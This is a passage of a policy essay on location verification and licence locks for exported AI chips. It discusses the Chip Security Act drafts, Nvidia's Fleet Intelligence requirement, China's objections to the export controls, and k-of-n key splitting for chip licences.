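The 2026 wording makes the task easier by targeting diversion instead of location. A delay-based check would only have to show that a chip isn't in China or another destination of concern. It can't reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, but that wouldn't matter as long as neither is a destination of concern.

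The 2026 version may also require exporters to report any failed check after a reasonable time for repairs. The 2025 draft required a report only when there was credible evidence that something was wrong, which a chip that has stopped replying may never provide. But ordinary breakdowns would produce a steady flow of reports, and officials would have to decide which to investigate.

Under both versions, the first requirement has to use techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the Act becomes law. This is sensible if the aim is speed, since nobody has to wait for research. But a better method invented six months later wouldn't count towards the first requirement, so the cutoff gives companies little reason to invent one.

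### Stronger protection comes later, if at all

The bill's second stage covers tamper resistance. Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would study ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling the mechanisms. Under the 2026 text, each study must cover a method's cost, its effect on the chip's performance and whether it introduces new weaknesses. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the method at scale. That cost matters most for deterrence, and there are hardly any published estimates of it.

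If Commerce found a stronger mechanism appropriate, it would have up to two years after the study ended to require it. If the law passed this month, the first study could end in late 2028 and the requirement could come at the end of 2030. By then, total AI computing power would have grown more than a hundredfold if it kept multiplying by 3.3 each year (3.3⁴ ≈ 119), and most chips exported in the meantime could lack the stronger protection.

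The change from "shall" to "may" makes even this date uncertain. Under the 2025 draft, Commerce would have had to require any improvement it identified, though it could have avoided this by identifying none. Under the new wording, officials can find that a tamper-resistant enclosure works and still leave it optional.

Both versions also say that nothing in them directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that may reduce what a chip can do, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area). These clauses don't ban Commerce from requiring such things under its other powers. They do show where the bill's sponsors expected to lose support, which is close to the point where software is not enough and new silicon is needed.

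The 2026 text requires Commerce to support research where this would speed up the improvements, but little money appears to be planned for it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the funds. That is barely more than NIST's minimum for a single chip research project, so Commerce would have to pay for any serious work on tamper resistance from another budget, most obviously the CHIPS Act research fund.

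The second stage also contains a version of CNAS's proposal to reward secure chips with easier exports. Commerce would recommend which export controls it could relax for products with the new mechanisms. The 2025 draft went further and suggested faster licensing.

### From a unanimous vote to the defence bill

The committee advanced the bill 42–0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Members mostly presented the bill as a measure against China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, says he wants confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military. In a release from Huizenga's office, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says the bill would carry out the location verification in President Trump's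 AI Action Plan.

After the unanimous committee vote, the Chip Security Act still had to get through both chambers. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, senators were considering three chip-security bills for the Senate's version, including the Chip Security Act.

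Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after news reports about his relationship with a technology executive. US officials reportedly suspect the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, and the executive's former employer is under investigation for smuggling GPUs. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later. House members questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate hearing followed on 3 December.

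On the day of that hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). These are the measures committee members want in the defence bill, so the group very probably includes the Chip Security Act.

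The measures were not yet law on 3 December, and Congress was still deciding what to include. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because it funds the military and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. That is an advocate's estimate, and it covers the measures as a group, so the chance for location checks alone could be lower. The House's defence bill also contains a disputed law on voter eligibility, which the two chambers may find harder to settle than the chip measures.

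### Whether the checks are feasible

The chip industry's main public objection to the bill was technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's engineers apparently took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

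Foster has an interest in the bill passing and the association has an interest in stopping it, but both accounts could be accurate. The association speaks for many companies, including some whose chips may lack the necessary attestation, whereas Nvidia was talking about its own products. "Feasible" can also mean different things. Nvidia can clearly write software that reports a chip's location, but Foster's account doesn't establish whether that software would stop a smuggler who has the chip in a private building.

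The objection that the checks were untested was already weak in March, because Nvidia had announced a location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, the previous December. The company confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling. Eighteen days after Foster's interview, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers, so it evidently considered basic location checks feasible by then.

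Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year. It would require companies to hold a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a check would confirm the licence before a chip could connect. That would be a usage limit, which the Chip Security Act is written to avoid. Such a bill might not pass a committee unanimously.

### The November rule on remote access

In November, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued new rules on remote access to AI chips. Under the rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the bureau wants to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by remotely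 using data centres in third countries.

This addresses remote rental, which location checks can't detect. Nvidia is applying the rules worldwide and supports a law that would give them a firmer legal basis.

The licences also make location checks more valuable to sellers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has set up a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that the new rules would slow sales to honest customers. But he said the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped get exports approved. In the adoption condition, an export licence adds revenue (W) that a research subsidy can't provide. The bureau may not have offered such a bargain, but one seller was willing to take it on the day Nvidia announced its requirement.

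### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some buyers

Nvidia's requirement applies to companies based outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets these customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

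Nvidia originally promoted the tool for other reasons. In a blog post in May, it said customers could use the tool to see all their GPUs around the world, monitor their health, and check their integrity with cryptography. The tool is free and open source. A data-centre operator might want all three functions even if there were no smuggling, which probably made the tool easier to develop and introduce.

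*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's judgement that the new compliance measures are a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing supports this reading, since Nvidia announced them the day before Huang's first session with Congress.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the number is growing, but this is plainly only a small fraction of Nvidia's chips. At $37,500 each, 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.75 billion, or about three days of Nvidia's sales. The comparison is rough because newer chips cost more and some of those sales are for other products. The 100,000 figure also dates from before the requirement took hold, so it mostly reflects customers who chose the tool.

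The requirement will raise the number by a limited amount, because the companies Nvidia has in mind own only part of the 29% of AI computing power that the five big American owners don't have. That 29% also includes computing power owned by China, American neoclouds, governments and AI developers with their own data centres.

These are still sensible customers to start with. If the smuggler's shell company in Malaysia had been required to run Fleet Intelligence, its chips would have stopped reporting or reported a different location once they reached China, and Nvidia could have refused to sell it more. However, Nvidia sells many of its chips through server companies and resellers, which would have to pass its terms on to the final buyer. The terms would be much less useful in a case like the alleged Super Micro conspiracy, where the accused had links to the server company.

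### Does this count as steering?

Nvidia announced the requirement within 19 months of the bill's introduction, while the NSTC took longer than that to set up and then collapsed. The comparison slightly overstates the speed of the legal route, because location checks on recent Nvidia chips need only software. Nvidia could not have added a new security circuit to those chips in 19 months, however much pressure it faced. For features that companies can add through software, though, law and sales terms have been much faster than any programme covered so far.

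It's less clear which kind of pressure led Nvidia to make the tool compulsory. The bill had already been public for 18 months, and eight months had passed since the 42–0 vote for it. Nvidia made the change within three weeks of Huang's resignation and in the same month as the new export rules. My best guess is that the scandal determined the timing and the bill had already determined what Nvidia would be expected to offer, but this would be hard to test because the events came so close together.

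The four tests of steering give a mixed result. Fleet Intelligence runs on products that Nvidia sells to everyone, not on a special government version. Nvidia would probably have built the tool anyway to help customers manage their GPUs, but it seems unlikely that Nvidia would have made it compulsory without pressure. So the pressure changed Nvidia's terms of sale more than its technology.

Nvidia's requirement only partly matches what lawmakers wanted. It covers one group of Nvidia's own customers, whereas the Chip Security Act would cover every exported AI chip of the relevant kind, from any designer. Under Nvidia's terms, the customer also runs the tool and gives the results to the auditors. This is weaker than having a trusted server challenge the chip directly, unless Nvidia or the bureau can confirm the results independently.

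It is too early to know whether the requirement will last, because it was only days old in early December. Nvidia can relax its terms as easily as it introduced them, for example if Congress loses interest or a rival wins customers by asking fewer questions. A law would be harder to undo and would also bind Nvidia's American rivals. But the 2026 text allows Commerce to waive its requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and other exporting countries have failed to deal with foreign chips that escape the rules.

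The episode resembles the spread of the TPM more than anything in VHSIC or Sematech. In both cases, a dominant company required an existing feature for its own reasons. Nvidia wanted to keep its access to foreign markets and the goodwill of Congress. Officials can create that kind of incentive without funding research, so the sixth premise is false for basic location checks.

### What a public programme could still add

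The case for state funding is stronger for tamper resistance. Fleet Intelligence depends on keys that Nvidia did not design to withstand an expert with physical access to the chip. Neither version of Huizenga's bill directs Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, and the studies of stronger methods come years later. If those studies began today, Commerce would have few working designs to evaluate. A programme that paid for enclosures and protected circuits now could produce some by the end of 2028. The law would then create demand for them, which VHSIC's radiation-hardened chips never had outside the military and space.

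There is also no common format for the records. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's tool for its own chips. An operator with chips from several makers might have to run several tools, and auditors would have to interpret each tool's records. Neither version of the bill includes a common format in its main requirement. Commerce could ask NIST to develop one with the companies, and Fleet Intelligence's open-source code might be an inexpensive and useful starting point.

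Independent testing would be worth paying for even if Congress passed nothing. Nvidia now designs the chip, writes the software and decides what counts as a satisfactory check. Outsiders can read the published code, but they can't learn from it how much it costs to extract a key or fake a location. A laboratory could buy the chips, hire skilled attackers and publish what a successful attack costs. If an attack cost $200 per chip, the requirement would hardly deter smugglers, and Congress would have reason to bring the second stage forward. If it cost $20,000, software might be enough for now.

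Export law is least useful for checks unrelated to exports. The 2026 text exempts chips in the United States, and Nvidia's new terms exclude American cloud companies. An international agreement on AI would need to cover those chips too, and inspectors would want to know how much computation a developer had used as well as where the chips were. Concern about smuggling gives Congress no reason to fund secure meters or certificates that protect a company's secrets. A public programme could develop them before any agreement exists, but without the commercial pressure that led Nvidia to act in November.

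## Whether chip buyers and other governments would accept the features

The seventh premise is that buyers and other governments will accept governance features instead of turning to chips without them. Nvidia's new terms for foreign neoclouds are too recent to test this. China's reaction to an alleged feature in 2025 is better evidence, although the Chinese government was not a neutral customer.

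### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.) According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims from American experts that someone could use the chips to track users or could disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor.

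American politicians had already been discussing such features in public. Earlier that year, Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned legislation to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably have wondered whether the chips contained other such features.

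The regulator may also have had a commercial motive. It acted weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China, and CSIS notes that Beijing had used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers. It's hard to say how much of the complaint was about security and how much about helping those companies.

The dispute suggests that proposing a feature can damage trust before anyone builds it. Leaving the feature out doesn't fully restore that trust, because outsiders can't confirm that a closed chip has no backdoor. A documented location check might be easier to defend than a claim that the chip has none.

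### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia responded in August 2025 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that building a control into GPUs to disable them would help hackers. Reber says good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can shut down a system, and that a kill switch would be such a flaw. He cites Clipper as a precedent and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts optional software that the user controls. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that engineers can patch flawed software but not a hard-coded backdoor.

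This argument is strong against a secret off switch but weak against a location check, which can't stop a chip. It applies partly to Petrie's licence blocks, which have no off signal for a hacker to send but would stop every chip if a hacker shut down the licensing authority for long enough.

The thousands of blocks also protect the restriction, not the owner. Suppose a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to accept a new licence, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one does so is

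1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 1,000 would fail at each renewal. Retrying would fix a temporary error but not a permanent fault. The designers could let a chip tolerate a few failed blocks, though this would make the lock slightly easier to defeat.

Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking much more than on kill switches. Early in 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run Fleet Intelligence. This requirement is consistent with Reber's objection to hardware controls because the tool is software, but it is hardly optional for a neocloud that must run it to keep buying GPUs. In its November announcement, Nvidia also promised a chief compliance officer and a national security team, but it did not endorse usage limits.

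### Who holds the location data

Another worry is that location checks would let the US government monitor chip buyers. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would hold the data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The software could not detect which models a chip was training. Operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, and power use alone can reveal when a company is training a model.

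A foreign buyer may not find this very reassuring, since the company holding the data would often be American and subject to American law. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department ask for reports in more cases. Fleet Intelligence leaves the checking to customers, which gives them more privacy but makes cheating easier. Any location check involves this trade-off, because giving owners more control over the check makes it weaker evidence for anyone else.

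Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a tracking system would be a target for hackers and could broadcast sensitive locations, and that owners could route the signals through proxies. The proxy objection is mostly wrong for delay-based checks, since a detour only makes the chip look further away. The risk of revealing sensitive locations is more serious, because even at a precision of 50 miles, a list of how many AI chips each region has would interest any intelligence service. An operator could reduce this risk by storing only whether each chip passed the check and deleting the measurements.

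### Whether buyers would turn to other suppliers

CSIS warns that American chips with built-in enforcement could drive customers to suppliers that seem more neutral, perhaps in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. It compares this to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also contributed, so the case doesn't show how much the software alone mattered.

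Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives than buyers of fighter jets. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, or over $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes. A new supplier would probably still depend on TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023. In 2025, Transformer described Huawei as far behind its American competitors in quality and scale.

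The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese buyers still want foreign chips. Chinese designers now make more than half of domestic AI chip sales. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 headline from a Chinese state newspaper, which reported an analyst's view that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" in China. But the article itself is about reports that a Chinese university had obtained several of Nvidia's H200 chips despite the export controls. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

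These figures can't show how many sales chipmakers would lose by adding governance features, because export controls, Beijing's support for its own industry and better Chinese chips all encouraged the switch at the same time. The smuggling shows strong demand for American chips, but those buyers weren't choosing between a chip with a location check and one without.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The three companies would profit if verification were required, but a buyer in Malaysia who now needs a US export licence may well agree with them.

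I expect location checks alone would drive away few buyers outside China. Usage limits are much riskier for buyers, because a dispute with the licensing authority could stop a whole data centre.

### Chips made elsewhere

A feature built into American chips has no effect on chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. This is a serious problem for limits on AI development, because developers could use unrestricted chips instead. It hardly affects efforts against smuggling, which aim to keep American chips out of China.

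*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the first report on flexHEG, suggests exempting small clusters from the rules and setting the maximum exempt size partly by what people can build with unrestricted chips. If anyone can use unrestricted chips to assemble a cluster equal to 50,000 restricted ones, there is little point in limiting restricted chips to groups of 10,000, because the limit would burden only the people who comply with it.

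A strict limit would therefore require China to build the feature into its own chips. China would presumably do so only under an agreement that also bound the United States, and each side would want to know who could switch off its chips.

### Coercion after the sale

A government that controls exports can already block sales of new chips to a country. A licence lock would extend that power to chips the country has already bought. Suppose a country's supply of new chips stops today while the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. After a year, the country's existing chips would still work, and it would have about 30% of the computing power it would have had by keeping pace. If those chips needed a new licence every 30 days and renewals stopped too, the country could lose nearly all of its computing power within a month.

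Chinese officials already object to much weaker measures. In July 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to plans to add three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual US defence bill. He accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). His quoted remarks concern supply chains and the treatment of Chinese companies, not backdoors.

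China responded similarly to the November rule on remote access. The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a US licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Since the rule doesn't depend on any new chip feature, leaving such features out would not end China's complaints about American control.

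Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that governments don't need special hardware for surveillance or control. They could sell powerful chips only to licensed cloud companies and order those companies to monitor their customers. This is a good reply to fears about a government's power at home. Abroad, though, this approach works only if the cloud company obeys, whereas a licence lock works even if the company refuses.

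### Splitting the keys

Dividing this power is one way to limit it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose that a chip accept new firmware only if k of n authorised parties have signed it. Clipper's keys were also split in two, but two agencies of the same government held the parts. That arrangement could stop a rogue official, but it did not protect foreign buyers from the government itself.

The same method could apply to licences. If k of n parties must sign a licence, n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With five parties, the possibilities are:

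| Signatures required (k) | Parties needed to license a chip | Parties needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every government to sign chip licenses would let any one of them shut down everyone's chips, while requiring only one signature would let each government license its own chips regardless of the rules.

No choice of k avoids this problem entirely. Suppose a country and its allies hold r of the keys. If r is at least k, they can license their own chips without the others' consent, so the others can't enforce a rule against them. If r is less than k, the others can stop their chips by acting together, whether to enforce a rule or to coerce them.

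Neutral parties can make this power harder to abuse. For example, licensing a chip could require signatures from three of five keys, with two held by the United States and an ally, two by China and an ally, and one by a neutral country. Neither side could then license its own chips or block the other's without the neutral country's help. This safeguard would depend largely on whether the neutral country could resist pressure from both sides.

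### A fallback and an open design

The proposed chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, so parties who withheld an update could shut them down. To prevent this, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also suggest letting owners always fall back to a permanently approved version that enforces only a maximum cluster size. A country that lost a vote would still have chips that worked in small groups. An owner could use the fallback to escape the other rules, but would have to give up the largest training runs, which are the main reason for having rules.

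Their design also addresses some of the concerns about surveillance. The security processor could work in a data centre with no outside connection, and it would send nothing out without the owner's permission. The owner could compile its firmware from published code. The processor could block forbidden jobs itself, without needing to report anything to a regulator. If it only signed reports instead, the owner would keep more control over the chip but would have to reveal more about its use.

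Reber's security objection still partly applies, because the extra processor has extensive access to the AI chip and gives attackers a new target. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reply that the processor should be as simple as possible, and that the enclosure and encryption would protect owners against attacks that work on today's chips. Whether owners would be safer overall depends on the quality of the implementation. The project's prototype, which uses ordinary parts and costs less than $5,000 per unit, was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

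A buyer also can't easily tell whether a chip matches its published design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose that all the parties monitor the supply chain, for example through random inspections.

### The same lock with two different sponsors

A hypothetical cloud company in São Paulo is considering buying 10,000 AI chips with a licence lock. Five countries hold the keys, three of them must sign each licence, and the design is public. The lock, keys and rules are the same whether the US government paid for the lock or a group that includes both the United States and China did.

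The company can't inspect every circuit, so it has a technical reason to care who paid for the work. A government could more easily hide a flaw if it supervised the engineers alone than if its rivals were working on the same project. But joint funding would give every member an early look at the design's weaknesses, and a government that found one might keep it secret for its own use. A company that mainly fears the US government would probably prefer joint funding, while one that mainly fears the Chinese government might not.

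If the US government also holds all the keys, the Brazilian company could lose the use of its chips in a trade dispute, even if the engineering was honest. Control of the keys therefore matters more than who provides the money, although a government that pays for the features may well expect to control them.

State funding can increase trust when it pays for published designs and independent tests, but it reduces trust when the work is secret or the sponsor keeps special access. CSIS recommends that NIST lead a review of the technology with industry and allies before Congress requires any controls on chips. NIST has the right expertise, but it held half of each Clipper chip's encryption key, which may make foreign buyers wary.

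A multinational programme would be harder to run than a national one. Research on tamper resistance also helps protect American AI models from theft, so the American government would be reluctant to share all of it with China. The members would have to agree on a budget, a design and a supply chain while arguing about export controls. A programme among allies would be easier to run, but it would do little to persuade China to accept the features.

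Joint testing requires much less cooperation. One government could pay for an enclosure, publish the design and sell samples to laboratories in Brazil, China and elsewhere, which could try to break it. Such testing would suit location checks and tamper resistance, where buyers mostly need to know that the feature does what its maker claims. It would not be enough for a usage limit, because foreign governments would also want a share of the keys before they let their data centres depend on the limit.
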